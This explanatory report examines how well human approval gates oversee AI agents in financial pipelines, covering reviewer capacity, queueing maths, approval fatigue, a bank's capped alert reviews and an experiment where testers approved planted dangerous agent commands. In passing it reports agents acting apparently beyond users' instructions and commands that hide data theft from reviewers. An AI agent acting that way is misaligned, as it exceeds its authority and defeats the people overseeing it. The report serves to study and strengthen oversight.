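# Human approval versus full autonomy in AI-run financial pipelines: review capacity and approval fatigue

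## What is an agentic financial pipeline, and where can a person approve it?

An agentic financial pipeline is a chain of steps, run largely by AI agents, that turns financial data into decisions, offers or payments. A bank might use one to process mortgage applications, an insurer to settle claims, and a company to pay its suppliers. An AI agent is software that receives a goal, plans the steps to reach it and carries them out using other programs, such as a credit bureau's database or a payment system. In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe agentic systems as ones that "sense their environment, set goals, and perform multistep tasks with little human input".

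The agents now entering finance run on large language models, which produce text by sampling from probabilities, so an agent can give different answers when it reviews the same loan file twice. Payment systems, by contrast, follow fixed rules, and a completed transfer is legally final. Davidovic and Tourpe see the main danger in an adaptive system that can make irreversible payments without proper controls.

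Financial decisions were automated long before agents existed. In the 1980s, American Express automated parts of credit authorization with the Authorizer's Assistant, a program built from "if–then" rules. Agents also do the work that people used to do between automated steps, such as reading scanned documents, reconciling figures that disagree, and writing the summary. People who did that work also looked at the file. Once an agent takes over, nobody may look at it unless the firm deliberately puts someone back. The firm does this with an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person accepts or rejects it.

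The data pipeline is the part that collects, cleans, matches and updates the records used to make decisions. The offer pipeline is the part that turns those records into priced offers, such as a loan, an insurance quote or a bid for a house.

### One loan application from end to end

Take an invented lender, the running example from here on. It makes 2,000 credit offers a day and employs four reviewers, each with six productive hours. One of its applicants, a self-employed electrician, asks for $10,000. Four gates could stand along the way:

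1. An agent pulls the electrician's credit file, bank statements and tax return, extracts the figures and matches them to a customer record. It finds two records that seem to describe the same man and proposes to merge them. At a *record gate*, the reviewer would see both records, the merged version and the documents behind the match.
2. An agent calculates his income, compares the file with the lending policy, and writes a memo that recommends approval. At a *credit gate*, the reviewer would see the memo, any discrepancies the agent flagged and, if the lender has built the screen well, the source documents one click away.
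3. A pricing model sets the terms, say three years at 11%, and an agent drafts the offer. At an *offer gate*, the reviewer would see the amount, the rate, the letter itself and perhaps the rates that similar applicants received.
4. The electrician accepts, which makes the contract binding, and an agent prepares the transfer. At a *payment gate*, the reviewer would see a name, an account number and an amount, next to the signed agreement.

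A person can also approve changes to the lending policy, the pricing model or the agents' own instructions. Each such approval affects every later application. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of Taktile, which sells software for financial decisions, told Adam Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, that firms should first test such changes against past decisions, and that people should keep the authority to approve and reverse them.

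Reviewers see less as the file moves along. Suppose the two records belong to different men, and the merge has added a stranger's salary to the electrician's income. The credit memo shows a comfortable income, the rate at the offer gate fits that income, and the account number at the payment gate is correct. Reviewers at the last three gates could do their jobs well and still approve a loan based on the wrong income. Wehmeyer thinks the industry should worry most about the agent that "gets something wrong in a way that looks right", and the merged record is an example.

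Auditors face the same difficulty. Traditional control testing examines single steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorization. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and auditing, says that with agents, auditors must also test the whole sequence of actions, including paths nobody expected. Reviewers at an approval gate can judge only what the screen shows them. Wehmeyer wants them to see which information the agent used and how it reached its conclusion. He has a product to sell, but it's hard to see how a reviewer with only the finished memo could have caught the bad merge.

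### Three arrangements, and an older one

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. If our lender required this approval at its offer gate, its reviewers would have a combined 24 hours to review 2,000 offers, or less than a minute for each.

With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. A supervisor at the lender might follow approval rates and average prices on a dashboard, and halt the pipeline when the numbers look odd. This protects customers and the lender only when the supervisor can react faster than the harm builds up. The supervisor might notice a bad pricing rule within an hour, before most of the day's offers go out, but can't stop an instant payment to the wrong account because it goes through before the dashboard refreshes.

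A fully autonomous pipeline runs from data to final action without a person approving individual cases. People still write the policy and may audit a sample of cases afterwards. The law also gives customers a right to human involvement in some credit decisions.

Firms can mix the arrangements within one pipeline. In Wehmeyer's insurance example, routine claims proceed automatically and unusual ones go to a person. The escalation rate is the share of actions the system sends to a person. If the invented lender sends 200 of its 2,000 daily offers to reviewers, its escalation rate is 10%. Suppose 20 of those 200 are harmful and the reviewers block 15 of them. Their catch rate, the share of the harmful actions they review that they block, is 75%. If they also block nine of the 180 sound offers, those are false rejections, and nine customers lose a loan they should have had. The catch rate doesn't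 count any harmful offers among the 1,800 that no reviewer saw.

Approval bandwidth is the number of decisions that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. Rubber-stamping is approval without examination, which can result from an impossible quota as well as from fatigue. A firm can also use software instead of a person at an approval gate. A hard limit is a rule enforced by software, such as a block on any transfer above the contract amount, that neither the person nor the agent initiating the action can override. An automated reviewer is a model or rule set that accepts or blocks another system's actions in place of a person.

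Banks used approval gates long before AI-run pipelines existed. Under the practice known as maker-checker, dual control or the four-eyes principle, one employee prepares a transaction and another approves it, and neither can do both. For example, a clerk enters a wire transfer, and a colleague checks it against the paperwork before releasing it. This is meant to catch one employee's careless mistakes and keep a dishonest employee from stealing without an accomplice.

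Replacing a human maker with an agent weakens the checker's review, even if her role stays the same. A human maker can prepare only so many transactions in a day, which keeps the checker's pile small enough to read. He also has a job to lose, and the checker can ask him why an account number changed. An agent that prepares transactions by the thousand removes the limit on volume and weakens the other two protections.

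### What a mistake costs at each gate

A wrong record is the easiest mistake to undo. If the lender keeps the old version, it can split the electrician's merged record in seconds, and an error fixed before an offer goes out does almost no harm. But nothing forces anyone to notice a bad record, so it can go uncorrected for months, affect several decisions, and reach a credit bureau in the lender's monthly reports. A faulty matching rule creates such errors in many customers' records at once.

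An offer reaches someone outside the firm. The lender can usually withdraw it before the customer accepts, but an online customer may accept within minutes, and then there is a contract. The loss on a single loan is modest and builds slowly. If the electrician's rate is two percentage points too low, the lender loses somewhat under $200 in the first year. If the rate is too high, he overpays and will probably never find out. The total becomes large when the mistake is in the pricing rule. At $10,000 each, a day's 2,000 offers would total $20 million at the wrong rate, an error worth up to $400,000 in the first year if every customer accepted.

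Moving money is fundamentally different because a transfer to the wrong account puts the whole $10,000 at risk within seconds. Davidovic and Tourpe say settlement systems execute authorized instructions irrevocably and without reinterpreting them, so no later stage will stop a strange but valid instruction. Card payments are easier to reverse because cardholders can dispute them. Recovering a completed bank transfer depends largely on the recipient and the recipient's bank.

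The damage from a payment error can also exceed the amount of money involved. Nacha, which governs the main US network for direct bank transfers, describes a panel discussion in *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026). The consultant Jagdeep Sahota warned there that one misdirected payment or one held-back payroll could put a bank on the front page. He advised against letting a model decide on its own to move money "just yet". This is a practitioner's judgment rather than a measurement, though it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

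These differences weigh against the narrowing view described earlier. The payment gate is the last chance to stop an irreversible loss, but its reviewer sees the least of how the case came about. Mistakes are easiest to correct at the record gate, but there they look like routine housekeeping.

### What financial firms let agents do by late 2026

"Agent" has no settled meaning in banking, so Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend skepticism about claims of adoption. Much of what runs without people is older machine learning. Upstart, an American lending platform founded in 2012, states that more than 90% of its loans are "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart", which is full autonomy by the definition above, at least on Upstart's side of the transaction. Toronto-Dominion Bank (TD), one of Canada's largest, has made similar moves in narrower areas. The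 2024 edition of TD's *Our Strategy*, part of its annual report, announced a model that approves some term life insurance applications in seconds, and the 2025 edition announced a platform that uses machine learning for credit decisions in car finance.

Language-model agents, by contrast, mostly prepare work for people. TD (2026) launched one in May for mortgages and home equity credit lines. It classifies the applicant's documents, extracts the key figures, calculates income, checks the results against selected policy requirements, looks for discrepancies and writes a memo for the underwriter. In TD's early results, the average time to produce a memo fell from 15 hours to under three minutes. iPhone in Canada's *TD Bank Just Cut Mortgage Paperwork From 15 Hours to 3 Minutes* (2026) confirms that an employee still makes the final call, so the agent's work ends at what this report calls the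 credit gate. The underwriter's review has not sped up comparably. TD also plans to introduce agents at every step up to the release of funds.

Other banks also report using agents to speed up the work around a decision. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) describes agents that cut the compliance review of a government-backed small-business loan from 8–10 hours to less than one. In a pilot, Customers Bank in Pennsylvania closed commercial loans in seven days instead of its usual 30 to 60, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that BNY and DBS use agents for back-office work, within limits. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) found banks letting AI score borrowers and draft loan memos,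 often without updating their own rules.

Consumer services have gone further with small purchases. Davidovic and Tourpe list Amazon's "Buy for Me", which completes orders on other companies' websites, and OpenAI's checkout inside ChatGPT. They also list tests by Visa and Mastercard of payments that agents start within preset limits. As of April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe judged that adoption was still early and that people typically reviewed and finalized the purchase.

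In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all ruled out letting outside agents move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorized connections may still read balances. The banks object to agents they don't control rather than to automation itself. JPMorgan is building its own tool for sweeping cash between accounts, and Schwab is rolling out an assistant called Charley.

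It is unclear how often outside agents misbehave. Citing unnamed sources, Madison Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that some agents had attempted actions apparently independent of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley, which blocks such agents, told her it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. Schwab blocks Meta's personal agent, Muse, dozens of times a week, and Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, called the number of blocked agents "not many" (Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026).

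Even a small number exposes a weakness in the customer's login, the gate that banks have relied on longest. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported two industry leaders' view that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. A customer who gives an agent her password also gives it her power to approve. Madison Mills's sources told her that many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed the agent's actions.

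## How many decisions can people properly review?

A team's approval bandwidth follows from how many reviewers it has, how long they can work, and how long a proper review takes:

approval bandwidth = reviewers × productive time per reviewer ÷ time per review

The hypothetical lender's four reviewers have a combined 1,440 productive minutes a day. If each offer needs three minutes, they can review 480 of the day's 2,000 offers, or 24%. Reviewing all 2,000 would leave 43 seconds for each. Spending three minutes on every offer would take 6,000 minutes a day, which would require 17 reviewers.

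The lender can look up its headcount and hours, but the three minutes are a judgment about how many errors it will accept. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts, and they assume that each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. The chance that a draft still contains an error after a review of length r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

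Here p₀ is the chance of an error with no review, κ measures the reviewer's skill, and p∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of reviewing would find. At the offer gate, the bad merge in the electrician's record counts toward p∞ because the offer letter doesn't show it.

Repairs also take up reviewers' time. Suppose 5% of reviewed offers come back later with an error, and the same four people need an hour to fix each one. That adds an average of three minutes per offer and cuts the team's approval bandwidth from 480 to 240. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking its work and making the expected repairs take less human time than doing the whole job by hand.

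### Why waits grow sharply near full load

A lender that sent exactly 480 offers a day to people who can review 480 might think it had matched the two perfectly. It would soon have a very long queue, because offers don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, the average time an offer spends in the system, including the review itself, is

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

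A reviewer who takes three minutes per offer can review 20 an hour. The table shows the average time from arrival to decision for one reviewer working alone and for four sharing a queue.

| Arrivals per reviewer per hour | Share of time busy | One reviewer | Four sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours | 76 minutes |

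Raising arrivals from 18 to 19.8 an hour increases the work by 10% but makes the lone reviewer's average turnaround ten times as long, because she can't save idle time for later bursts. She can clear a backlog only as fast as her review rate exceeds the arrival rate. Suppose ten extra offers arrive at once. At 18 arrivals an hour, she can review two more offers an hour than arrive, so she needs about five hours to catch up. At 19.8, the difference is 0.2, and she needs about 50 hours, or more than eight working days, during which other bursts will arrive.

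The formula assumes that offers arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are long, that no offer leaves the queue unreviewed, and that the queue has run long enough to settle. Close to full load, settling takes a very long time, so the five hours are a long-run average, not a forecast for a particular day. Real pipelines break the other assumptions too. An agent that releases its offers in batches makes the waits longer, and pooling reviewers makes them shorter, as the last column shows. Once the arrival rate reaches the service rate, the queue keeps growing and there is no long-run average wait. With 2,000 offers arriving and 480 reviewed each day, the invented lender would fall behind by 1,520 a day. By the end of a five-day week, it would have 7,600 offers waiting, almost 16 days' work.

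Uneven review times can cancel out a saving in average time. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulated examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts hide an error that later requires rework, so the AI route averages about 51 minutes, nine fewer than by hand. Yet if a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because occasional long rework delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only when the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but a bank could check its own case by logging how long its staff spend on each file, including rework.

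*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which the firm can still undo the action cheaply. If the wait is longer, as it would be for almost any instant payment, a reviewer is nominally in the loop but too late to help. *SARC* therefore requires the system to deny an action when nobody can review it in time. This protects the lender's money, but it also means the system refuses applicants with sound loans when the review queue is full.

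### Wait, hire, hurry or review less

The best-documented examples of financial firms running out of reviewers come from anti-money-laundering work. Software flags an unusual transaction, and an investigator decides whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report. The money has usually moved by then, so the investigator isn't approving the transaction, and most of the software was conventional. But like the invented lender, these firms received more cases than their people could examine.

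One response is to let the cases wait. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, had a backlog of about 18,000 alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from NYDFS, New York State's financial regulator. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. From February 2021 to September 2022, the period NYDFS examined, an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began and 129 before the report went out. Potentially criminal activity could continue on the platform meanwhile. Block agreed to pay $40 million for this and other failings. A backlog at an approval gate would harm different people, since the firm would keep its money while the electrician waited for his loan or took one elsewhere.

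Hiring more reviewers preserves the time per review, but only helps if they review well. The invented lender would need 13 new reviewers. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, needed far more. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023), its monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level, and by the end of that year it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts. Coinbase then hired more than a thousand outside contractors to "burn through" the backlog, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The law firm McDermott reports that an audit checked a few contractors who had together cleared over 73,000 alerts, and more than half of those clearances failed a quality check. Headcount alone is therefore a poor measure of approval bandwidth.

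Whether it's better to review every offer quickly or fewer offers slowly depends partly on how soon a reviewer starts finding errors. Suppose each minute of review finds half of the findable errors that remain. Three minutes would then find 87.5% of them, and 43 seconds about 39%. If the lender has no idea which offers are risky, spending three minutes on each of 480 offers finds only 21% of the findable errors in the day's 2,000, so spending 43 seconds on every offer finds more. This assumes that a reviewer starts finding errors in the first second. If he first needs a minute to open the file and understand it, the 43-second reviews find nothing, while the 480 slower reviews still find 18%. The hurried reviews would also leave 2,000 records of human approval that an auditor couldn't easily tell from records of real reviews.

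That leaves reviewing less. Bartolucci and Vivo work out when a sensible reviewer would bother to check a draft, and the answer is when the chance of an error exceeds

π* = θ ÷ (κK)

where K is the loss from an error that escapes, κ is again the reviewer's skill, and θ is the cost of keeping everything else in the queue waiting. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the cut-off. In one of their examples risky drafts become more common, and the cut-off moves from about an 11% chance of error to about 33%. The reviewer lets more doubtful drafts through just when there are more of them, and he needn't be tired or careless to do it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the direct cost of a review and a congestion cost that can climb more and more steeply as the queue lengthens. A firm that budgets only for reviewers' wages leaves the congestion cost out.

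A firm can set such a cut-off openly, by deciding how much risk it will accept and hiring enough reviewers to match. It can also start with the staff it has and let their capacity determine the cut-off.

### U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

For at least five years, U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, set its review workload according to how many staff it had. The fullest public account is the 2018 *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports.

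U.S. Bank set Searchspace, the commercial program that monitored its transactions, to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. A risk-based setting would have flagged everything above a certain level of suspicion. The bank also ran 22 searches for particular suspicious patterns and capped the six that produced the most alerts. One cap fell from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, according to a statement of facts that the bank's parent company later agreed with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The bank grew over the same period.

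For much of this period the bank employed between 25 and 30 investigators. In 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it still had only about 30. One employee noted that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In December 2009 the officer who ran the anti-money-laundering program warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". Compared with 2007, he projected 47% more suspicious activity reports and 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, with 15.6% more staff. He asked for a meeting, got no answer, and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators. In June 2013 its searches of wire transfers flagged over 57,000 customers, some of them perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

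From 2007, the bank reviewed samples of alerts that fell just below the cut-off and would normally never have reached investigators. In November 2011, staff concluded that, on average, half the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept exposing a problem it wasn't fixing.

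A new officer took over the program in 2012 and ordered an end to the monthly limit of 500 alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced it with a fixed risk score that they had chosen to keep producing about 500 alerts a month. Anyone who inspected the settings after that would have seen what looked like a risk threshold. The caps on the six searches stayed until 2014.

Under a later settlement with its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank re-examined old transactions, generally covering only six months for each failing. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth more than $700 million. Limits on alerts accounted for 1,528 of the reports and about $318 million. Most of the rest came from money transfers the bank hadn't monitored and high-risk customers it had failed to identify. The look-back generated about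 11 alerts for each report, a much lower yield than the earlier samples, probably because those samples came from just below the cut-off. Lifting the caps would therefore have caught a lot of suspicious activity, but investigators would also have had to review many innocent transactions.

FinCEN set a $185 million penalty but credited payments to other authorities, so the bank paid FinCEN $70 million. The parent company's $528 million settlement with prosecutors consisted of a $453 million forfeiture and $75 million for the OCC (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*). The Federal Reserve (2018) imposed another $15 million, bringing the total to $613 million. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. By the time of the settlement, the bank had 228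 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

U.S. Bank fixed the number of reviewers and limited the number of alerts to match, so staffing determined how suspicious a transaction had to be before anyone looked at it. The failure was that investigators never received some of the alerts they should have. The memos describe an overworked staff, but the case isn't evidence of approval fatigue, because FinCEN didn't find that tired investigators had dismissed the alerts they did receive without proper review.

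The hypothetical lender could make the same mistake without intending to deceive anyone. Its engineers would only have to adjust the escalation rule until it sent reviewers about 480 offers a day, then describe the result as the lender's appetite for risk. The test the bank abandoned would also reveal this. Each week, the lender could take some offers from just below its cut-off, give a reviewer plenty of time to check them, and count how many were harmful.

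### Do agents make the shortage worse?

Many recent papers argue that AI agents will overwhelm human review. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate G at which a system generates decisions that need approval with the rate H at which a person can meaningfully verify them. A firm can raise G by running more agents in parallel, but a reviewer's attention limits H. When G far exceeds H, people keep approving decisions, but they rely on proxy signals rather than understanding each decision.

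Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this condition "oversight saturation". Their framework, written for the Australian government, deals with systems in which several agents pass work to one another, so the activity a person must follow compounds with the number of agents. The invented lender has the same problem on a small scale. Each loan passes four gates, and if the same four reviewers had to approve every loan at every gate, they would face 8,000 requests a day and have less than 11 seconds for each. Reid and colleagues warn that scrutiny can become superficial long before a failure reveals it. They base this warning on established research on people supervising machines and report no measurements from a saturated team. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers software work, acknowledges that nearly all of its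 evidence on human oversight predates today's long-running agents.

The person approving an agent's actions may also have another job to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal with an agent while also granting permissions, judging its accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of each step. A loan officer with a sales target would face these competing demands, unlike a dedicated reviewer. This is a reason to count only dedicated review time in the bandwidth formula.

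Reid and colleagues recommend that firms set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and, when requests exceed it, impose a delay, pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that firms will do this voluntarily. In its model, the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it, and the pressure to automate leads firms to deploy unchecked work instead of waiting for a person. The model is theoretical, but U.S. Bank behaved much as it predicts, with far older software. FinCEN's director said the bank chose to cap its alerts "rather than to increase capacity" (FinCEN's announcement of the penalty).

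More accurate agents don't necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose 1% of the lender's 2,000 daily offers are harmful, and its reviewers pick 480 at random. On average, about 15 of the 20 harmful offers go out unseen. If better agents halve the error rate while volume triples to 6,000, there are 30 harmful offers a day. The reviewers now see only 8% of all offers, so about 28 harmful ones go out unseen. That is almost twice as many as before, even though each customer is less likely to receive one.

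Volume may not triple. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, cites an analysis of over two million scientific preprints. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%. That gives referees much more to read, but it is less than a doubling, and it comes from a field where anyone can submit. A lender's volume depends on how many people want to borrow, and an agent that writes memos in three minutes doesn't increase that number. The argument applies more strongly to work that agents start themselves, such as record changes, unsolicited offers and requests to one another. The lender controls the volume of this work and can limit it if it's willing to give up some speed.

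The other half of the argument is also too strong, because reviewers' capacity can grow. Better tools can shorten a review, as First Internet Bank's agents did, though the time saved doesn't show whether staff still catch the same errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes experiments in which people engaged more with checking AI output when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were clearer. Programmers can often run a test to see if code works. No test proves that a borrower will repay a loan, but a screen that links each income figure to the right line of the tax return would save a credit reviewer a lot of searching. If that halved the lender's review time to 90 seconds, the same four people could review 960 offers.

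Software can also take over part of each check. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how much checking then gets done:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human checking load)

where m is the part of the checking that software can do at any volume. If software does 20% and people can cover half of the rest, the checked share is 60%. Suppose the lender's software took over half of the checks on every offer, such as comparing the rate with the pricing policy, and people needed 90 seconds for the remainder. They could cover 48% of the offers, and the checked share would reach 74%. The formula describes capacity, not errors caught, and the checks that are easiest to automate may not be the ones that matter most.

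The largest gain comes from exempting some actions from individual review. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and have people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or uncertain. If the invented lender could let 1,600 routine offers through automatically, its reviewers would have 400 left, at the full three minutes each. They would be busy 83% of the time, and under the same queueing assumptions as before, an offer would spend about six minutes with them on average. The safety of this approach depends on whether the 1,600 offers really are routine. If 0.5% of them are harmful, eight harmful offers go out every day without human review.

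## Do people catch dangerous actions when approving an agent's work?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve something harmful. The best measurements of how often this happens come from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents on a large scale. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs for the user. In its original default setting, it stops and shows the user a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. This approval gate is like the invented lender's, except that a programmer may see hundreds of prompts a day, usually in the middle of other work.

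### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran a controlled test of these approvals and published it in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

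The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it would have allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
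| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human reviewer would have been most useful for the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but the testers caught only about 5% of those. A firm that blocked every command rejected by either auto mode or the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 using auto mode alone. A reviewer could help more by using information the software doesn't have. For instance, one of the lender's reviewers could phone the electrician and ask about the second salary.

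### Fatigue explains only part of the failure

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while auto mode's catch rate stayed level. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but even testers who had just started approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 commands and still approved 874. By that estimate, the decline during the session accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses (4%), so shorter shifts and more breaks would have prevented few of them. Fatigue could explain more of the misses if testers had picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in earlier work, because that habit wouldn't show up as a decline during the session.

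The decline is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw one planted danger, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the danger at random, or how many testers met it early and how many late. Testers could only meet it late if they got through the first 50 prompts, and people who get that far may have clicked quickly from the start. The overall figure of 13.6% doesn't depend on this comparison.

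The testers caught a far smaller share of dangerous actions than the 39% in the example of the hypothetical lender's 43-second reviews, even though the dangers were in plain sight. If the lender's reviewers had to review all 2,000 daily offers, 20 of them harmful, and caught the harmful ones at the testers' rate, they would stop two or three a day. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because lending differs from coding.

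### How much the experiment can support

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which guards against miscounting but not against a favorable choice of commands, and Anthropic doesn't list the commands it used. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode beats constant prompts but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of a separate claim about how well auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

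It is also unclear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. The difference matters because someone who can't read a command can't tell that it is dangerous, whereas a payments clerk at least knows what an account number is.

The testers had no stake in the code and nothing real to break, which probably lowered the catch rate. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised it. A bank employee who would have to explain a missing $10,000 has more reason to look, so the 13.6% may well be too low for finance. But even at double that rate, reviewers would miss almost three-quarters of the dangerous actions, too many for case-by-case approval to be a reliable safeguard. With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points in each direction.

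A bigger gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless actions, or how often auto mode did on the same sessions. A catch rate means little without these figures, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches every danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives figures for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The 89% therefore applies to clearly dangerous commands, which a bad merge in a customer's file rarely is.

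Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment measured people clicking through prompts during other work. A dedicated reviewer with three minutes and the right documents might do far better, but a firm can't assume it has such reviewers just because its procedure requires approval.

### People who expect threats catch more of them

The catch rate was very different in a browser game where players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes about 409,000 of their decisions. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats.

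The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. In Anthropic's experiment, each tester faced one planted danger and had no reason to expect it. The comparison is loose because the players chose to take part and saw different commands, but it suggests that many people can recognize a dangerous command when they are looking for one, and that the testers had more trouble with attention than with knowledge. A lender's reviewers are closer to the testers' situation, since most of the offers they see are sound.

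Unlike the experiment, the game also measured how often people blocked safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine cleanup command 45% of the time.

Players did best when the danger was visible in the command itself. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes an entire disk, and 35% of commands that overstepped the agent's task, such as one that reads stored passwords. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. It looks harmless but runs whatever script the project's settings file contains. In the game, that script sent data to an outside address, and the agent's log showed this just above the prompt. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that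 stole data or ran hostile code.

A payment to a familiar supplier can hide a danger in the same way. If an agent has already changed the supplier's account number in the company's records, the payment screen will still show the usual name and a plausible amount, but approving the payment will send the money to the new account.

User review also fails outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't make an informed choice. Some reports involved both. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often review fails. It does show that some failures result from information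 missing from the prompt, and a rested, careful reviewer would miss these too.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic wrote that such a high rate suggests many users click reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it.

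Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous and the reviewer never blocks a sound one:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions blocked, on average | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger | 10 | 99% |
| Catches 13.6%, like the testers | 1.4 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% |

The best possible reviewer and a pure rubber-stamper are one percentage point apart. Real reviewers also reject sound actions, which hides even that difference. In general,

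approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f

where d is the share of actions that are dangerous, c is the catch rate and f is the share of sound actions that the reviewer rejects. With d at 1%, a 97% approval rate means 30 rejections per 1,000 actions. They could consist of all 10 dangerous actions and 20 sound ones, or of one or two dangerous actions and about 29 sound ones. The two reviewers would look identical on a dashboard.

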